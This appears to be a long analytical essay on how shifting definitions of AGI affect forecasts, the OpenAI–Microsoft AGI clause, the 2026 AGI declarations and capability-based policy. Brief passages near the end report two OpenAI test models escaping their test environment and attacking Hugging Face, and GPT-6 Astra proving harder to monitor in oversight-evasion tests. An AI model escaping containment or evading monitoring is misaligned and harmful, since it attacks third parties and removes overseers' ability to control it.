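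Small errors matter most when the bar rises almost as fast as the machine improves. If the bar rises 8 points a year instead of 6, the machine takes 20 years to reach it, and at 9 points a year it takes 40. If the bar rises by 10 or more points a year, the machine never reaches it. If the bar falls by 6 points a year, the machine reaches it in 2.5 years.

Forecasts can also keep slipping when the bar is fixed. A forecaster who believed the machine was gaining 10 points a year when it was gaining only 4 would produce the same column of dates. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the machine against a test that does not change.

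### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A small change of wording can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some gave dates for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the 2016 survey had defined strictly as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, others gave dates for *full automation of labour* (FAOL), when machines could do the same for every occupation.

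| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers expect full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though the definitions imply that FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation.

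Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But with a sample this large, chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, attribute the later date to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Many respondents may have read it that way, but the definition requires only that machines *could* do every occupation, so those respondents would have been answering a harder question than the one they were asked. People may also picture a particular surgeon or judge they would not want to replace when they read "occupation", but something small and mechanical when they read "task".

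A journalist can therefore use the same survey to report either that researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 or that they expect it in the next century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to both questions, and expresses moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them prevents writers from choosing whichever date they like, but it produces a date that neither group gave and hides how much the wording matters, which is the most interesting result. The paper expresses much more confidence that reports should show the range of individual answers.

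Comparing surveys from different years is safer if the questions stay the same. The 2023 questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, so a change of definition can't explain why the HLMI date came 13 years closer and the FAOL date 48. A change of respondents might explain part of the change, since the 2023 survey had about four times as many participants and drew them from six publication venues instead of two. Sarma and colleagues note that framing a question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years under one definition, about the size of the whole HLMI change. The drop is easier to trust because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction.

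AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, and its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the 2024 round reached more than 1,000 researchers that December. Their median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, roughly 28 years earlier. Everyone can see that this forecast was far off, but nobody will be able to judge an AGI forecast unless the forecaster first says what would count as AGI.

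### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting site, combines its members' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. Each question has *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide when and how it is settled. In January 2020, Anthony (2020) listed four things a single AI system would have to do in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Seven months later, Barnett (2020) asked about a more capable system in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of Barnett's question under the same title that gives its criteria in full.

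| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which people could do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Pass a Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
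| School or work skills | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Practical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The "weakly general" criteria are close to a typical-human standard. The other question's standard, "at least some humans", is much more demanding because different people could meet different criteria, as with Nilsson's list of jobs. Few hobbyists who could build the car could also score 75 percent in every academic subject on the list.

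A system could meet all the criteria in Barnett's "general" question without resolving Anthony's "weakly general" one, because only Anthony's includes an Atari game. The "general" question could therefore have the earlier forecast, even though its name implies a harder test.

So far they have kept it. The table shows medians at several dates.

| When | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
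| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for "weakly general" AI moved about two years later while AI systems were improving quickly, then moved nine months earlier. The criteria stayed the same throughout.

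The median forecast moved later partly because time passed without a qualifying machine. In September 2025 Metaculus members put a 25 percent chance on a date before 10 January 2026, and their median was 16 April 2027. When that January date passed without a qualifying machine, that 25 percent was ruled out, and the midpoint of the remaining 75 percent was the old forecast's 62.5 percent mark. The old forecast's 75 percent mark was 19 May 2030, so if all dates between the old median and that mark were equally likely, the new median would be around the end of October 2028. It would be somewhat earlier if early dates were likelier than late ones. The forecast of June 2028 is therefore about what one would expect if members had learned only that the question was still open.

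More waiting should have pushed the date further back, so it doesn't explain the later move to September 2027. Members probably became more optimistic that a system would soon pass, although a change in who was forecasting could have had the same effect.

Most of the delay concerns an old Atari video game. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and business. Of the four criteria, Mollick counted all but the Atari game as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4.

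But three different models achieved those passes, and the question requires a "single unified software system". Counting them together repeats the error of combining Ana's translation with Ben's bookkeeping. Barnett's question has a similar rule, whose stated purpose is to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together for the test. The system must be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its answers or to name the parts of the car while assembling it. The single-system requirement is now a small obstacle for the SAT and the Winograd test, since a leading model of 2026 could presumably pass both.

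The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement is harder to meet because the player has to climb ladders, collect keys and avoid traps, with very few points to show whether a plan is working. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an AI system that uses a computer, calls the "weakly general" question resolved "in spirit" since 2020. The post credits GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that played Atari games, with surprising generality, but neither could do the other's tasks. At least one trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the single-system rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, which has since passed.

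The Turing test may not be settled either. Metaculus administrators found in transcripts of earlier Loebner contests that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and used this to interpret what a prize-winning test would involve. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk for five minutes, so an administrator who reads the fixed text strictly might not accept their result.

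A Metaculus listing from the second half of 2026 showed both questions as open. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people, which suggests that an attempt at the Atari game would probably succeed, though *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps. Beating a 1980s game under a 100-hour limit brings a company little publicity, so the date of "weakly general AI" may partly depend on when somebody runs the test.

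Forecasters disagree even when the criteria are fixed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a median date of 2081 for criteria much like Barnett's. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI dates. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

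### One forecaster, several targets

Comparing one person's forecasts over time removes differences between people, but the definition can still change. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published an unusually full record of its members' forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* plots the median forecasts for AGI of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, from 2018 on. According to the graph's notes, the early points were about different events.

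| Date of forecast | What Kokotajlo was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-machine intelligence parity | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | High-level machine intelligence | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | A "point of no return" | 2030 |
| November 2023 | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | December 2030 |

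The quickest change was Kokotajlo's, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, but the event being forecast also changed, from HLMI to a point of no return. This is the moment when people lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it could come well before any machine does every task better than human workers. There is no record of what Kokotajlo would have said about HLMI in November 2020, so nobody can now say how much of the 20-year shift was due to evidence.

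The two earliest medians are also reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of parity by 2040, and the group noted that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". Eli Lifland, another member, gave dates for two different milestones. In 2020 he gave 2041 for Metaculus' "weakly general" AI, and in 2021 he gave 2060 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the 19-year difference should not be read as a delay. The project handles this problem reasonably well by quoting the original wording and marking its guesses, but anyone who copies the graph without the notes loses that information.

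Switching statistics can mislead in the same way as switching definitions. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, a 15 percent chance in each of the next two years, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year, called the *mode*, is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. According to the project, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared its old mode with newer medians or model results and reported a large delay. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. If that means mid-2028, as the project assumes, his median had moved by about two and a half years by January 2026, not by nearly four.

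During 2026 the group relied on separately named milestones:

- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI, so its AGI is beyond any individual person.

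In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a median of November 2027 for the same milestone. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

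The headline dates of December 2030, mid-2028 and 2027 are not directly comparable, because they refer to TED-AI, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher respectively. Read as forecasts of a single milestone, they would suggest that AGI had come three or four years closer. The forecasts for TED-AI alone show a similar shift. Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 in January, and by November everyone in the group thought TED-AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. This change reflects evidence, because the milestone kept its name and meaning. The largest single influence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

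Forecasters can change how they recognise a milestone without changing the milestone itself. The April forecast used *time horizon*, the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80 percent reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, reducing the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. On that simple calculation, roughly a third of the forecast's shift from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from the lower requirement, though the group's full model is more complicated.

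The August update added a method that is less sensitive to the pass mark. Lifland and colleagues consider *uplift*, how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 39 would raise the target for uplift minus one from 19 to 38, which is one more doubling and adds only five months.

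FutureSearch's chart compares many forecasters who had never agreed on a target. It puts them all under one definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters, and says it included those whose definitions seemed close enough. The chart also includes Metaculus, although neither of its questions is about labour and one requires a robot.

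The chart is therefore a poor guide to whether one forecaster expects AGI earlier than another, but it is better at showing whether forecasters are moving their dates closer or later. If someone's own definition is stricter than the shared one and always adds about three years to their forecast, it doesn't affect the change between their old and new dates. FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters moved their dates closer between 2023 and 2025, and that many then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it closer. That pattern would be misleading only if many people had changed their definitions in the same direction at about the same time.

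### What the remedies give up

A forecaster can avoid these shifts by writing fixed criteria and never changing them, but the two Metaculus questions show the drawbacks. In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the question about *weakly* general AI was still open because no AI had met its requirement to explore 24 rooms in an Atari game. The question about general AI is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. It requires a machine to assemble a model car, which could exclude one that does every office job, but it doesn't require the machine to finish a project that takes weeks or have an original idea. Fixed criteria also rule out justified corrections when a test turns out to measure less than people thought.

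Barnett's question can resolve even if nobody runs the test. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Relying on the developers' statement is quick, but it gives part of the decision to people who may benefit from the answer.

A forecast can also let a panel decide whether AGI has arrived. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, experts gave AGI a median date of 2050. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's own panelists agree that it exists. The definition, as reported in Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), requires AI to outperform the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. If the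 panelists' standards rise, the date gets later even if machines improve as expected. A forecaster who allows for that change can still be right, but must then predict the panelists' opinions as well as the machines' progress.

The panel's date is 23 years later than the one in the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year was simply "AGI 2027". Lee points out that this was the only one of the report's nine predictions whose key term had no definition. The report marks its own predictions every autumn, and scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Its rules require a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that can't be used to mark a prediction that states no conditions.

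Several named milestones give more information than one date. Someone preparing for job losses can watch a different milestone from someone worried about AI that improves itself. But readers have to remember what each name means, and headline writers usually want a single year. The AI Futures Project's milestones are also hard to observe. No company is likely to dismiss all its human researchers as a test, so evaluators need a substitute measure, such as uplift, and have to decide what score counts as reaching the milestone.

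Forecasts of particular measures are easier to score than forecasts of AGI. In October 2026, Todd checked 18 months of them and found that most people had underestimated how fast AI would improve. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Fixed measures like these can help distinguish a changing definition of AGI from slow progress. Progress on them was faster than expected, so it would be hard to blame slipping AGI dates on slow progress. Someone could still argue that AGI depends on abilities these measures miss, such as learning on the job.

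Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for practical signs, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These effects matter whatever the AI is called, but they are harder to trace to a cause, because a company's research may also speed up when it hires more people or buys more chips. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

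Effects on the whole economy take longer still. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there wasn't one, although AI had far exceeded expectations in mathematics. A government that waited for a jump in GDP before preparing for AGI would learn about AGI only after businesses had adopted it widely. If regulation or high prices kept businesses from using it, the government might not learn about it at all.

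Forecasters who improve their definition can also give a forecast under the old one for one more round. Statistical agencies can do this when they revise a price index, by publishing the old and new versions together for a while. The forecaster in the earlier example would say, "2029 by last year's definition, 2034 by this year's." With that one extra number, readers could see that evidence moved the forecast three years earlier and the new definition moved it five years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo could do the same whenever they change the pass mark for an Automated Coder.

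## Effects on contracts, company claims and public debate

When a contract depends on whether AGI exists, the parties need a single answer, whereas a forecaster can publish a separate date for each definition. From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI existed, so the two companies had to agree on how they would know.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

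In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would fund its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The arrangement excluded anything that counted as AGI. Greg Brockman, who signed the announcement and is now OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

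The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master "more fields than any one human", like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. No person fits that description. Under OpenAI's charter, published the year before, machines only had to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A court could not have used either definition to decide exactly where Microsoft's rights ended, but in 2019 no system was close to meeting either one.

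A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly used profit as the test for AGI. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which had seen documents OpenAI gave investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement kept a comparison with humans at commercially valuable work and added the profit target. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

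A profit target measures scale as much as ability. An employee who earns an employer $100,000 a year in profit would need a million years to reach $100 billion, but a million copies of a machine with the same ability would need one year. A very capable machine could also take a long time to reach the target if competitors sold something similar. With the same machine and sales of $200 billion a year, a company that keeps 25 percent as profit reaches the target in two years, while one that keeps 5 percent needs ten. The reported wording also required only the *ability* to earn the money, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a forecast of future profits was enough.

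Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) described this power as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. In October, the companies signed a new agreement that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

A great deal still depended on the word. OpenAI (2025) listed the terms:

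- Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud kept exclusive access to OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

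The announcement did not give the panel members' names, their definition of AGI or their voting rule. The voting rule alone could have changed how capable a machine had to be. Suppose five experts would recognise AGI at scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 respectively. A majority would verify AGI at 80, but a panel that required unanimity would not do so until 100.

If, hypothetically, OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent of it, each year that the panel waited would have cost OpenAI $10 billion in payments to Microsoft.

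In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Microsoft also said that OpenAI's new funding and partners did not alter the October terms. In April the companies changed those terms so that OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

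The April announcement did not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. Brockman confirmed in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered any of the contract's provisions.

| Agreement | What AGI would have changed | Who would decide | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's role as preferred partner covered only earlier technology | Not announced | Not announced |
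| 2023, as reported | Microsoft's commercial rights would end | OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Exclusive rights, research rights and revenue sharing would end | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A contractual definition that the announcement did not give |
| April 2026 | Nothing announced | Nobody | Fixed dates in 2030 and 2032 |

The companies made the contract easier to apply by tying it to a date, 2030, instead of to what a machine can do. This was sensible for businesses that need to know what they owe each other, but it means that even two companies with billions of dollars at stake did without a definition of AGI rather than agreeing on a better one.

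### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the clause disappeared. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman told reporters people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI, and that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

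Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment. He now thought it had come in bits and pieces and that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

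The remarks in these reports don't include a test that Astra had to pass, so readers had to rely on their news source's definition, and those definitions differed. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the charter, while *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave a much shorter definition.

| Report | Definition attributed to OpenAI | How much work it covers |
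|---|---|---|
| Franzen | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Most |
| Forlini | An automated system that does all economically valuable work as well as humans or better | All |
| Constantin | Systems that are generally smarter than humans | Not specified |

A machine that outperformed people at 60 percent of valuable work and was useless at the rest would count as AGI under the definition in Franzen's article but not under the one in Forlini's. No person could meet Forlini's definition. All three articles covered the same briefing and appeared on the same day, so people can end up with different standards for AGI even when no expert has changed a definition.

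Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived. He was responding to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026). The AGI Society reviewed declarations by two company heads and found no definition, test or threshold in either.

Jensen Huang declared twice in one year that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. People revived the term to distinguish broad machines from ones that were good at certain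 tasks, so "AGI for certain tasks" comes close to meaning narrow AI.

Some replies to Brockman were about the term AGI rather than the model. Siegler, a technology writer, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, and joked that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read the remarks as a historical claim. On this reading, Astra might begin an era without meeting any measure of AGI, just as the first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones. This charitable reading fits what Brockman said about looking back, but it makes the claim very hard to test in the present.

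Bauschard, who writes about education, judged Astra to be "proto-AGI". In his view, nobody had yet shown publicly that Astra could reliably match human intelligence in every part of life, invent things without a set goal, or do most paid work better than people. Most people would fail the last two standards. Only the first compares Astra with an ordinary person, and even that depends on how much of real life one person has to handle.

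Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is weaker criticism than it sounds, because Goertzel has decades of expert experience, and a machine that could do only what he can might still be far more capable than a typical adult. It matters more whether Goertzel can do things that Astra can't, and his remark about creativity suggests that he can.

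### Who gains from a low bar or a high one

A company launching a model benefits from a low bar for AGI, because the term attracts more attention than a version number. A company that sells chips benefits too. TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded in both declarations as if he were trying to sell more chips, and noted that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra and another 400,000 that would soon come online. People who want strict regulation quickly may also prefer a low bar, because it makes the matter urgent.

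Others benefit if AGI stays out of reach. Microsoft did before April 2026, because its exclusive rights would have ended when AGI arrived. A company that raises money to build AGI can keep raising it only until AGI is built, unless it announces a further goal. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with an example of such a goal. At a White House press conference in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would come after it. Critics who have argued for years that language models could not lead to AGI also have their reputations to protect.

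Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. They also argue that the term's vagueness helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private investment and public spending. The Microsoft clause gives some support to their first claim, because a definition based on the profits owed to investors is an economic arrangement. But the same company can want a lower or higher bar depending on the purpose. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early when that could free it from obligations to Microsoft, and it would have a reason to deny having built AGI if a law placed heavy duties on anyone who had. Knowing that a definition serves somebody's interests therefore doesn't establish whether it sets the bar too high or too low.

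An interest in the answer also doesn't make the answer wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is AGI. The company that made it would announce AGI 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing the announcement should raise the listener's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

If an independent evaluator would announce AGI 80 percent of the time when it had been achieved and 10 percent of the time when it had not, its announcement would raise an estimate of about 30 percent to about 77 percent. The company's own claim is much weaker evidence, but it would still raise the estimate.

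Statements against a speaker's own interests deserve more weight. It would have been striking if Microsoft had agreed in early 2026 that OpenAI had built AGI, because Microsoft would have lost money by saying so. The timing of Brockman's remarks matters for the same reason. Before April, a sceptic could have said that he made such remarks to end the payments to Microsoft. By September, he no longer had that motive under the announced terms, though he still had a product to launch.

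### New names for the goal

Executives can also avoid the dispute by using a different term. In a 2025 remark, Son treated AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Hanna and Bender report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2024 that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. By the end of August 2026, Huang was calling the milestone senseless, and a week and a half later he announced that the industry had reached it.

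Changing the goal from AGI to "superintelligence" can have the same effect on public debate as raising the bar for AGI, because both keep attention on the next machine. Changing the name is more honest, since listeners can tell that the goal is new, but it helps only if the old goal was defined. If AGI was never defined, a company can announce that it has passed AGI and is now working on superintelligence, and nobody can check the first claim.

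On September 29, 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition unchanged, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter, so it affects only what officials write.

Most of the writers discussed so far use "superintelligence" for the top of the scale, but the government's new vocabulary applies "Super Intelligence" even to the filter that sorts an agency's email. If a department bought ten chatbots and reported them as Super Intelligence systems, a reader who knew only the older meaning could think it had bought machines more capable than any human. People who know only the new meaning could mistake a warning about superintelligence for a complaint about software in general, or think that a proposal to ban superintelligence would ban spell-checkers. Both mistakes would make it harder to discuss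 the most capable systems, which now need another name in official documents.

### "Not AGI yet" and the public

People who object to a rising bar worry most about its effect on the public. For years, companies and researchers have presented AGI as the point at which AI becomes extremely important. If experts answer each new system with "this is not AGI", many listeners may hear "this is not important yet", even though the experts may mean only that the system forgets what it learned last week or can't do the work of a Nobel laureate. The public would then be reassured for years and have little time left to prepare by the time a system met the highest definitions. The forum writer who proposed grades such as "baby AGI" had a similar concern.

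An incident in July 2026 supports one premise of this argument, that a system can matter a great deal without being AGI. OpenAI lost control of two models it was testing, and they broke out of the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Forlini, one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar games. Judged by that score alone, the model would have seemed very far from AGI.

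Fried reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety rules, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. These findings would be just as worrying if critics were right that Astra is not AGI.

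The other premise, that the public takes "not AGI" to mean "not important", is less certain. Some people may never have heard of AGI, and others may worry about AI for reasons unrelated to the label, such as jobs or fraud. A newspaper report of a break-in by an AI model can alarm readers without mentioning AGI.

A low bar could also make people pay less attention to AGI announcements. If a company announces AGI and daily life goes on as before, people may ignore the next announcement. The full headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* adds that the writer is "done buying into the hype". That is one journalist's reaction to one executive, but it is the reaction that opponents of early declarations expect. Hanna and Bender would go further and stop treating AGI as a real destination, because they think the term does not refer to any particular technology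 that is about to arrive.

These two worries are compatible. People who repeatedly hear that AGI has arrived could learn to ignore such claims, while repeated denials could lead them to ignore the systems themselves. Both problems come from relying on a single term to convey how seriously to take AI.

### Rules based on specific capabilities

Policy can depend on a threshold for a specific capability instead of the AGI label, as the launch of Astra shows. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing after determining that the model could reach its critical cybersecurity threshold, and it limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's statement that AGI had probably arrived did not require any further action.

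A rule about a specific capability also makes disagreement easier to resolve. Two experts who can't agree on whether a model is generally intelligent can test whether it breaks into the same set of well-protected computer systems. Bauschard similarly argues that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI, so teachers have no reason to wait for philosophers to agree. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* applies the idea to safety in its title.

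However, a list of capabilities can miss a danger that nobody thought to include. It can also miss a dangerous combination of skills. A model might fall just below the thresholds for cyberattacks and for deceiving people, yet be dangerous because it can do some of both. A system that can learn almost any task may also acquire a dangerous skill after testing ends. A sensible policy could therefore also measure the breadth of a system's abilities, without asking whether the system is AGI.

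Companies can also change their thresholds. OpenAI wrote its own cybersecurity threshold, and a company under pressure could redefine "critical" to mean something more extreme. Outside checks are limited. Constantin points out that the US government's review of Astra before release was voluntary and was not official clearance, and that the European Commission can use its own evaluation powers only once a model is on the market. A threshold for a specific capability is easier to check than a definition of AGI, but someone outside the company must still be allowed to check it.

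### How to measure the effect of the label

A survey experiment could test whether the AGI label changes public concern. Researchers could give everyone the same description of an AI system and randomly vary the last sentence. One group would read that experts do not consider the system AGI, another that experts do, and a third would read nothing about AGI. Everyone would then say how worried they were and whether they supported mandatory safety tests. If "not AGI yet" reassures people, the first group should be less worried than the third.

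Suppose half of the people who read nothing about AGI support mandatory tests, and a label changes that share by five percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To test whether people pay less attention after repeated declarations, they would also have to vary how many earlier announcements people read about, or follow the same people for a year or more.

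Ordinary polls on whether AGI exists are harder to interpret. If 30 percent of the public said yes one year and 45 percent the next, the increase could come from better machines, looser definitions, or a well-publicised announcement like Brockman's. Asking every year whether the same imaginary machines count as AGI would help pollsters separate looser definitions from the other two explanations.
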